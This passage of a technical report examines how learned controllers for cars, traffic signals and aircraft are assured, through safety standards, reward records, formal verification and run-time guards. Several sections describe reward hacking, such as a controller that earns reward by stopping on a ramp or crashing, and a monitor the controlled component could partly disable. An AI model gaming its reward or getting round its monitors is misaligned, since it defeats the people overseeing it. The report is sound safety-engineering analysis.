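| Probabilistic model built from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passes every test except the third. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot meet the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advise going back to stage 3. Their process worked as intended, because a deliberately awkward test by a separate team exposed a weakness that random tests had missed.

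The passing results were accepted too readily. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would score 60.2 or better in about 8 per cent of such 1,000-mission tests. The failure to meet the success target near the obstacle is no more certain, since 57.6 per cent is only six missions short. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report an average. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16 and half the missions would break the rule. The reward doesn't reflect the per-mission limit either, because it penalises the first step in a zone as much as the twenty-first.

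The reward does not include energy, and neither do the vehicle's 48 inputs, which are all distance readings. To encourage exploration, training episodes also ran for up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy lasts. A vehicle that reached the goal at step 300 could therefore receive the reward for getting there and still fail its main requirement. In the internal tests, a mission could end only at the goal, in a collision or with no energy left. About 32 per cent neither reached the goal nor collided, so they must have run out of energy. That is over four times as many as hit the obstacle. Adding an energy term to the reward might not have fixed this, but a reviewer would have had good reason to ask for one.

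The printed formulas contain two errors. One subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. The other swaps the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so the formal check would require collisions in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results make it almost certain that the program was correct, but a second reader would have caught both errors, and either could ruin a controller if it got into the code.

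### Whole vehicles, industrial machines and aircraft

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around a safety case, and its third edition added lorries to its scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The 2026 paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, so it includes the components that choose actions. It lists topics for developers to consider, but according to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, these lists are not exhaustive and meeting the requirements may not be sufficient. The scope text does not mention training objectives.

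ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to industry in general. It sorts each use of AI by how closely it affects a safety function and by how well existing methods can assure the technology. Usage level A1 covers AI in a safety-related system that can make decisions automatically, and level D covers AI that cannot affect a safety function. Technology in Class I can follow existing standards, and Class II needs additional methods. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared, but uses at level D do not need them because the AI is isolated from the safety function.

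Level C is the relevant one for a learned controller behind a guard. At this level, the AI isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the guard has to intervene. Suppose a guard fails once in 10,000 interventions. If it has to intervene once in 1,000 hours, a dangerous action gets through about once in 10 million hours. If a different reward leads the network to trigger the same guard every hour, a dangerous action gets through about once in 10,000 hours. The reward can therefore affect safety even when the guard recognises every dangerous action.

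TR 5469 also briefly discusses reward hacking. Its example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows them and misses events elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the main system has earned its reward. This would help against a component that causes its own sensors to give false readings, but not against a reward that is a bad proxy for the intended goal. On the ramp, an independent check would have confirmed that the cars' mean speed was high.

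The report provides information but imposes no requirements. The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists that part as a project begun in February 2025. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI describes the scope as all types of AI technology unless the text states otherwise, so it should include learned controllers.

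Aviation has been more cautious. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for aircraft and the ground systems that manage air traffic, named ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first issue is limited to supervised learning in systems that stop learning before use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides based on the seventh draft. That issue also excludes functions above design assurance level C, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

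The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue, and even the first is late, after about 1,800 comments in one ballot. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but by October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026, and June 2027 for a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning. An aircraft maker that wants to certify a controller trained on a reward will therefore have no dedicated standard for some time. That may be better than a standard that appears to cover such a controller without requiring its reward to be examined. The exclusion applies to the training method, so the first issue could still cover a network that learned to copy pilots. The slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, which works for a controller only if somebody has chosen the right thing to measure.

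None of these documents is binding in itself, though a law, a regulator or a contract can make a standard compulsory. As of October 2026 they compare as follows:

| Document | Status | Binding in itself? | Covers components that choose actions? | Requires a review of the training objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Guidance, 2021 | No | Partly; written for supervised learning | No; assumes correct safety requirements |
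| AMLAS-RL | Research proposal, 2025 | No | Yes | Developers must record the reward; no separate approval |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | No | Yes | Not by name; a gap in the specification counts as an insufficiency |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024 | No | Yes, though BSI's example only recognises signs | Not among the requirements in BSI's example |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No | Yes, as part of the vehicle | Not mentioned in its scope |
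| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, 2024 | No | Yes | No; describes reward hacking and remedies |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | No | Yes, by its scope | Open until publication |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | No | Only after supervised learning | Rewards are outside the first issue |

A careful developer could examine the reward under almost any of these standards, and an assessor could ask for that examination. But in most cases, a developer who left it out would not clearly break a rule.

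### A running record of the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. Developers already publish model cards, but these describe a trained model at one moment, whereas designers update a Reward Report whenever they change the system or learn something from its use.

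The proposal covers a system's actions, its objective and its adaptation to new data. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the effect of the objective with route planning, where the same traffic model recommends different roads depending on whether it minimises arrival time or fuel. They also mention Los Gatos, California, where suburban roads became congested because routing software sent drivers down a short cut that could not take the traffic. A record of only the software's prediction accuracy would not show this problem.

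Their appendix includes a hypothetical report for traffic control, based on Project Flow, research software for training automated cars in simulated traffic. For the cruise controller, some entries might read as follows, with invented details:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Penalise squared acceleration, and each metre per second below the set speed by $k = 0.18$ |
| Reason | A smooth ride without holding up other traffic |
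| Left out | Braking by the cars behind |
| Assumption | Regaining 40 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds, which following drivers can easily handle |
| Evidence against it | Frequent hard braking behind the car in road tests |
| Proposed change | Reduce $k$ to 0.007 after complaints about harsh acceleration; the time rises to about 56 seconds, so the assumption no longer holds |

The last entry would make it hard to record the change as "retrained for comfort". A report of this kind could have shown which version of the reward was used to train the policy that now sets the speed limits on Interstate 24, and that the team kept adjusting the guards while the reward stayed the same.

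A Reward Report does not improve a poor proxy. A developer could record "mean speed, to shorten commutes" without noticing a problem. A supplier may also refuse to publish its reward, though it could give the report to an assessor in confidence. Where the trade-offs come from recorded driving, there may be no short formula to report. The report would then have to describe the drivers, how the scenes were selected, the loss, and the trade-offs measured in test scenes such as the one with the cyclist.

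### The temptation to prove the system safe

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. In his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work largely as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and stop once they have enough.

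Learned controllers make it more tempting to fill an assurance case with favourable evidence, because such evidence is so easy to produce. A developer can run a million simulated journeys overnight and add the high average reward to the case, although that figure does not support the claim that the reward function is right.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that any safety document can be written in bad faith or in a hurry, and that an explicit argument at least gives a critic something to attack. An assumption is easier to find when it is listed in a table than when it is left unstated in a pile of test reports. This reply is fair if there is a critic with some power to hold up approval. Separate verification teams, as in AMLAS-RL and the BSI example, help to provide one. UL 4600's lists of topics also help, by making developers address subjects they might have preferred to leave out.

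Another practice is to write down what would defeat each claim and then look for it. For the claim that a reward is right, the defeater is a behaviour that people would reject but that earns more reward than the intended one. A reviewer can often find one with pencil and paper. For the reward based on mean speed, it is stopping on the ramp, and for the CARLA driving reward, it is crashing halfway instead of staying parked. If a reviewer finds none, the claim gains some support, but much less than a proof would give, because the search depends on the reviewer's imagination. An outside assessor can do this directly only if the developer hands over the reward.

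## Formal verification and readable policies

A reviewer looking for behaviour that would disprove a claim can test only a limited number of cases. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range and ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. It examines the trained network, so a proof holds even if the training reward was poor.

### A proof for two hidden units

A property pairs a region of inputs with a set of permitted outputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it as

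$$x \in X \implies F(x) \in A$$

where $F$ is the network. For the speed-limit policy on Interstate 24, $X$ could be every input with traffic slower than 35 miles an hour, at any occupancy, and $A$ every limit except 70. Tests could sample thousands of these inputs, but a proof would also cover the values in between. It would settle whether the policy ever selects 70 when a few cars are crawling along an icy road.

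Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero. Here is an invented cruise controller with two such units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, d-5), \qquad a = 0.2\,h_1 - 0.2\,h_2$$

The input $d$ is how far the car is below its set speed, in metres per second, and $a$ is the acceleration in metres per second squared. The property to prove is that $a$ does not exceed 2 for any $d$ from 0 to 15.

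The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network. The first unit, $h_1$, lies between 0 and 15 and the second, $h_2$, between 0 and 10, so $a$ lies between $0 - 2 = -2$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. This range is too wide to prove the property. An acceleration of 3 would require $h_1 = 15$ and $h_2 = 0$ together, which is impossible because the first needs $d = 15$ and the second needs $d$ to be at most 5. The method includes this case because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on $d$.

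Splitting the analysis into two cases proves the property. If $d$ is at most 5, the second unit is off and $a = 0.2d$, which is at most 1. If $d$ is above 5, both units are on and $a = 0.2d - 0.2(d-5) = 1$. The acceleration therefore never exceeds 1.

The first unit needed no split because $d$ is never negative. With $n$ undecided units there are up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Practical tools use bounds to show that most units stay on or stay off throughout a region, and split only the rest.

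### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a table of scores for every advisory in every situation, aiming to avoid collisions with few disruptive alerts. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and needed over 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers had room for about 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

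Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores. Their first objective, squared error, treated all errors alike, although a small error can change which advisory has the best score. When the table called for a turn, the network trained this way gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. A second objective penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

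Later work replaced the single network with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Every network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of this prototype with a tool that postpones case splits for as long as it can. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often decided all the others. The table gives seven of the properties, with total running times:

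| Property | Networks and result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear" scores better than a fixed threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 proved for each | 11 hours |
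| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 proved | 5 hours |
| 7. With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. With a large difference in height after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11 hours |

The remaining three held, each for the single network on which the team checked it.

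The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. That may well have been the right decision, and it shows that a counterexample can reveal a mistake in the property, so somebody has to judge whether the network or the property is wrong.

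None of the ten properties tests whether the original table struck the right balance between preventing collisions and avoiding needless alerts, so a network could satisfy all of them and still reproduce a bad balance.

### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have improved much since then. Their developers compete each year on a common set of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The problems still include ACAS Xu, and one tool, PyRAT, proved each of the first 28 instances in about two seconds or less. Even the quickest property in the 2017 study took about five minutes per network on average, though on older hardware. A supplier who retrains a small controller could now repeat its proofs the same day.

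The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on some of the problems, including one from the smaller second track, show how much the difficulty varies:

| Problem | Adjustable numbers in the network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
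| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control (second track) | Not stated | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify. Some of its instances change only a few pixels, which probably leaves most units fixed. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, which test whether small changes to a picture can alter the network's classification. The winning tool found such a change in 36 of them. The overall rate of 94 per cent does not predict success on a new controller, because the people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty.

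In the cruise-control row, the winner proved 34 instances and two other tools refuted 17. There are only 50 instances, so at least one was both proved and refuted, presumably because it lay so close to the limit that rounding affected the answer. Under the rules, a counterexample that falls short of breaking the limit by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but is not grounds to penalise a tool that reports a proof. An engineer can avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter limit than the car needs.

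Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955. Vibecheck gave none and came second, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An assurance case would need such a proof before it could rest heavily on a tool's result.

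### Following the car over time

A limit on each decision does not limit what a series of decisions can lead to. A car that never accelerates harder than 2 metres per second squared can still run into a lorry. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the policy $\pi$ with a model $f$ of how the vehicle responds:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$$

The tool starts from a set of states $x_0$ and calculates a set that contains every state the car could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses reach-avoid properties, which require the system to reach a target and stay out of unsafe states on the way. Exact calculation often requires too much computation, so many tools use approximations that never accept a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

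The two-unit cruise controller shows how this happens. If it makes one decision a second, then $d_{t+1} = d_t - a$. If the shortfall starts between 0 and 15, it is at most 14 a second later. A crude tool that tracks only the range of each variable would subtract a value between 0 and 1 from a value between 0 and 15, and get a range of −1 to 15. The upper bound would stay at 15 however many steps it took, so the tool could never prove that the car regains speed.

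Dividing the starting range into 15 strips helps. In the top strip, from 14 to 15, both units are on and the acceleration is exactly 1, so the whole strip moves down to between 13 and 14. But dividing each range into 15 parts would produce $15^5$ boxes, or about 760,000, for a model with five quantities, such as the speeds and positions of two cars and the acceleration of one.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives safety proofs for a car that a neural network drives straight along a highway. The proofs do not follow the car step by step, and they hold for any length of driving time. The proven controller is safe for any choice of the model's parameters.

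The usual way to obtain such a guarantee is to find a condition that, if it holds at one decision, will also hold at the next. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next decision, it covers about 3 metres and then needs about 76 metres to stop. A rule that allows this acceleration only when at least 80 metres ahead are free therefore leaves room to brake. If the rule adjusts the required distance to the car's speed and makes the car brake whenever less is free, there will still be room to brake after every later decision.

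The network then only has to avoid actions the rule forbids in each single decision. A verifier can check this in advance, or a monitor can enforce the rule while the car drives. In both cases, the guarantee holds only if the model's parameters match the road. On ice, for example, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about 225 metres to stop from the same speed.

### Policies that people can read

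Engineers can also replace the network with something a reviewer can read. The two-unit controller reduces to one question, which is whether the car is less than 5 metres per second below its set speed. If it is, the acceleration is a fifth of the shortfall, and otherwise it is 1. A decision tree is a longer chain of such questions. To distil a network into a tree, engineers record what the network does in many situations and fit the tree to these records.

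A decision tree may need an enormous number of branches to match a large network exactly, and a short one makes mistakes. Julian and colleagues tried trees of up to 100 megabytes on the ACAS Xu table. These still chose a different advisory from the table in over 6 per cent of states, and a 100-megabyte tree is too large for anyone to read. If engineers install the network and use the tree only to explain it, a reviewer may approve behaviour that the network doesn't have.

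A team at Texas A&M University transferred what a neural network had learned about controlling traffic signals to a formula that engineers can understand and regulate. In a simulation of a real junction, the formula reduced delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with commonly installed controllers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *π-Light* that the formula did not perform as well as the network, and attribute the gap to the formula's fixed structure. They add that a program trained to imitate a network may be unable to outperform it.

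Gu and colleagues therefore searched for a program directly. Each program assigns a priority to every route through a junction, adds up the priorities for each phase of the lights, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. The search starts from an empty program and adds or changes instructions, such as "add the number of waiting cars" or a simple "if". It runs each candidate in a traffic simulator and favours those with short average travel times. A limit of six elements in each sequence and two levels of "if" keeps the programs short.

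The best program for one junction in Hangzhou adds the number of cars waiting in the incoming lane to the number within 150 metres of the junction. If the outgoing lane holds more than 12 cars, the program subtracts them. A reviewer can work out what this means for a single car on a side road. The car counts once as waiting and once as close, so it scores 2. If a car passes along the main road every three seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, three or four cars are always within 150 metres, so the main road scores at least 3 and the side-road car waits until the flow breaks. A reviewer can also see within a minute that the program includes neither waiting time nor pedestrians.

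Readability cost little performance in these simulations. The table gives average travel times in seconds:

| Road network | Junctions | Hand-written pressure rule | Best neural controller | π-Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 | 1 | 121 | 103 | 91 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 1 | 139 | 121 | 119 |
| Los Angeles | 4 | 588 | 490 | 437 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 261 | 248 | 231 |
| Jinan | 12 | 340 | 295 | 275 |
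| Manhattan | 48 | 316 | 196 | 204 |

The programs also transferred well. One that the search found for Hangzhou 2 averaged 278 seconds in Jinan, almost as good as the program made for Jinan. MPLight, the best of the neural controllers in Jinan when trained there, averaged 1,241 seconds in Jinan when trained in Hangzhou.

The comparison changed both the form of the policy and its objective. The search for π-Light used average travel time across the whole network, whereas neural controllers of this kind usually learn from local measures such as pressure at their own junction. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better objective. The results also don't extend to driving from camera images, where no short list of counts describes the scene. But traffic signals have few inputs and few possible actions, and for them the results make it hard to argue that an unreadable policy is necessary.

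### Proving that the car merges

Most of the properties above are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A controller that does nothing satisfies many of them. A network that always outputs zero acceleration would meet the limit of 2, and a proof that a merging car never collides could hold for a car that stops on the ramp forever. An assessor can find this gap by asking whether a parked car would satisfy every listed property.

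Even properties of an active controller are easy to overlook. The 2026 competition included 50 new instances for ACAS Xu. Judging by their name, they test whether an output always moves in the same direction as an input changes. Four tools refuted all 50. Researchers had been proving ten properties since 2017, but that work had not revealed these failures. The failures may be harmless, as with property 2, and Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the new instances.

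A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the car merges. No test of finite length can refute it, because a car that has waited ten minutes may still merge in the eleventh. Adding a deadline makes the property testable. For the two-unit cruise controller, the property could require the shortfall to drop below 1 metre per second within 20 seconds. Starting at 15 metres per second, the shortfall falls by 1 each second for ten seconds and then by a fifth of its remaining value each second, reaching 0.84 after 18 seconds. Smaller starting shortfalls never take longer, so this calculation covers them too. A network with a tenth of the acceleration would also meet the limit of 2, but it would take 180 seconds and miss the deadline.

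For a realistic network, such a proof takes a lot of computation. Covering 30 seconds at ten decisions a second requires chaining 300 copies of the network. If each copy has 300 hidden units, the proof may involve up to 90,000 undecided units, compared with 300 for a single copy.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this by finding a quantity that falls with every decision until the system reaches its goal, as the shortfall does here. A verifier then needs to check only one decision at a time. The competition's drone problem is of this kind. Two tools decided all 80 instances, but the third best decided only nine. The drone model was also a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the drone itself. Such a quantity is hard to find for a merging car, because a car waiting for a gap is not necessarily closer to merging a second later.

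A proof that a vehicle will merge also needs an assumption about other drivers. A safety proof can allow for uncooperative traffic, but drivers who close every gap would prevent any safe merge. Engineers might assume that a four-second gap appears at least every 20 seconds, but they would need traffic data to support this, since it could be true at noon and false at rush hour.

Engineers also have to choose the deadline. Ten seconds might rule out every safe controller on a busy road, while ten minutes would let a car block the ramp for most of that time. They have to decide how to trade delay against risk, as they do when they write the reward.

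## Run-time guards around a learned controller

Engineers can use a run-time guard to enforce a rule instead of proving in advance that a network obeys it. The guard checks each action the learned policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break the rule, so engineers can build it without understanding how the network chooses actions.

### The monitor in the signal cabinet

Traffic signals have had run-time guards for at least half a century. Hill (1975), in *Multi-channel AC conflict monitor*, patented a circuit that senses which signal lamps have power. If two conflicting streams of traffic get a green light, the circuit takes over from the controller and makes the lamps flash. Hill's design lets the controller override the monitor for certain combinations of lights. This would be a weakness with a learned controller, because the component being monitored could disable part of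 the monitor.

According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, the monitor in modern cabinets can also detect a missing or shortened clearance interval (the pause between conflicting greens), a voltage outside its normal range, and the loss of the signal that shows the controller is working. In each case it forces all the lights to flash red, whatever the controller outputs. California's rules (Caltrans, 2026) allow the monitor to start the flashing at any moment and require the flashing to continue if the monitor is removed or switched off. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, accepts that other means may prevent conflicting greens, but leaves the road authority, not the supplier, to decide whether they are adequate and to defend that decision.

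This monitor is easy to trust because its rule covers every pair of traffic streams. Eight streams form only 28 pairs, so an engineer can mark each one as compatible or conflicting by hand. The monitor reacts only after the wrong lamps have lit, which works because its electronics respond faster than drivers do, but a guard on a moving car has to act before anything has gone wrong.

### Switching while recovery is possible

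The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the architecture was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

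The difficult part is the timing of the switch. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres from a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet. But if it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop, so no braking controller can save it. The monitor must therefore use a smaller set of states, $S_r$, from which the trusted controller can still avoid the hazard. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the rule roughly as

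$$u = \begin{cases} u_{learned} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S_r \\ u_{trusted} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers can work out $S_r$ in advance, as with the 75 metres, or the monitor can simulate the trusted controller from the predicted next state and check that it stays safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that run-time checks can replace a proof of the backup controller. In its case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

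A weak backup controller makes a guard more restrictive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the region from which the backup can certifiably recover limits what the main controller may do. If the backup can brake but not steer, it has to take over in situations that a swerve would have resolved.

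In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after an override. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the learned component and retrains it after an override. Retraining may well improve the policy, but it also changes it after its safety review.

### Masks and shields

An action mask, like the one on Interstate 24, removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. A typical policy gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$ and turns the scores into probabilities. With a mask $m_a$ that is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones, the probability becomes

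$$p(a) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose a signal controller gives three sets of green lights scores of 2, 1 and 0. Without a mask, it chooses them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the top choice would cut short a green that has just begun, the mask removes it, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a mask of this kind with eight possible pairs of signal phases. Its rules include minimum green times, clearance intervals, and the barriers that make both phases on one road end before those on the other can begin. A mask built from these rules alone could still leave a car waiting on a side road indefinitely. A further rule could prevent this by permitting only the side road's green once a car has waited there for 90 seconds.

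Shields extend the idea to actions whose danger appears later. The program needs a model of how the system moves from one state to the next. In a common form it calculates the risk $q$ of an action as

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} q(s',a')$$

where $P$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and the risk is 1 in any state that is already a hazard. The minimum means that the controller acts as safely as it can from then on. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$.

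*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a small grid world with slippery ground next to lava. Both shields kept violations low during training. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

A threshold of 0.001 limits the probability of disaster for each action, so the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. A policy that gains by taking the full permitted risk at every decision has an even chance of disaster after about 700 decisions, or less than 12 minutes at one decision per second. The objective determines how often the policy takes that risk.

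*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that hands over to ordinary adaptive cruise control when no permitted action remains.

### Braking with a barrier function

Acceleration varies continuously, so a guard cannot list every permitted value. Many guards use a control barrier function instead. This is a quantity $h$ that stays at or above zero as long as the system can still avoid the hazard. For a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary lorry, with braking $b$, a suitable choice is

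$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The guard permits an action only if

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

so the margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ at each decision. If the policy's action fails this test, the guard substitutes the nearest action that passes.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second is 100 metres behind a stationary lorry. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and its controller makes ten decisions a second. Its stopping distance is 75 metres, so the margin is $100 - 75 = 25$ metres. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the margin must be at least 22.5 metres after the next decision. An acceleration of $a$ would leave about $22 - 0.5a$ metres, so $a$ can be no higher than −1 and the car must start braking gently. If the policy keeps commanding constant speed, the guard's braking grows to about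 4 metres per second squared after one second and 5 after two.

With $\gamma = 1$ the same car could hold its speed for another 0.8 seconds. The guard would then brake at 4 and, a tenth of a second later, at the full 6. Both settings stop the car in time if the numbers are right, but the setting that brakes later depends much more on their accuracy. Jäger and colleagues also warn that such filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

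### A safe distance to the car in front

The lorry in that example stood still. When the vehicle ahead is moving, the guard has to assume something about how hard its driver might brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), makes these assumptions explicit. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their minimum distance is

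$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a_{max}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_{max}\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and takes time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a_{max}$. It then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder. The last term is the stopping distance of the front car, which travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{max}$.

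Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a_{max} = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 8$. The distance is then $15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.3 \approx 79$ metres. These values are illustrative, and changing them has a large effect. The last column gives the traffic that one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this distance:

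| Assumptions | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 79 m | 1,280 |
| The rear car brakes at 6 or harder | 39 m | 2,450 |
| The same, and the front car brakes at 6 at most | 20 m | 4,260 |
| As above, but a response time of 1 second | 103 m | 1,000 |
| As above, but the front car stops dead | 135 m | 770 |

The simulated peak on Interstate 24 had 1,850 cars per lane per hour, too many to fit if each car kept the distance in the top row. The 20-metre gap allows more than twice that traffic, but it is safe only if no car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s². In the bottom row, the car in front hits a stationary lorry. The ordinary formula leaves this case out, presumably because few people would accept the 135-metre gap it requires.

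*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other, and derives monitors that measure whether a simulation agrees with the model. For traffic in general, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a proposal under which there would be no accidents provided that every car followed the rules.

IEEE, an international engineering association, has written a standard for assumptions of this kind, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard sets a minimum list of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in common driving scenarios. The assumptions concern how people and vehicles move, so a natural example is the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. The aim is to make automated cars safer without restricting them unnecessarily.

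The standard specifies which assumptions a developer must consider but does not set their values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes how to choose values, update them as a scene develops and validate them. Two companies could therefore follow both documents and still keep distances as different as those in the table. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, complying with the recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

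### What guards prevent and what they cost

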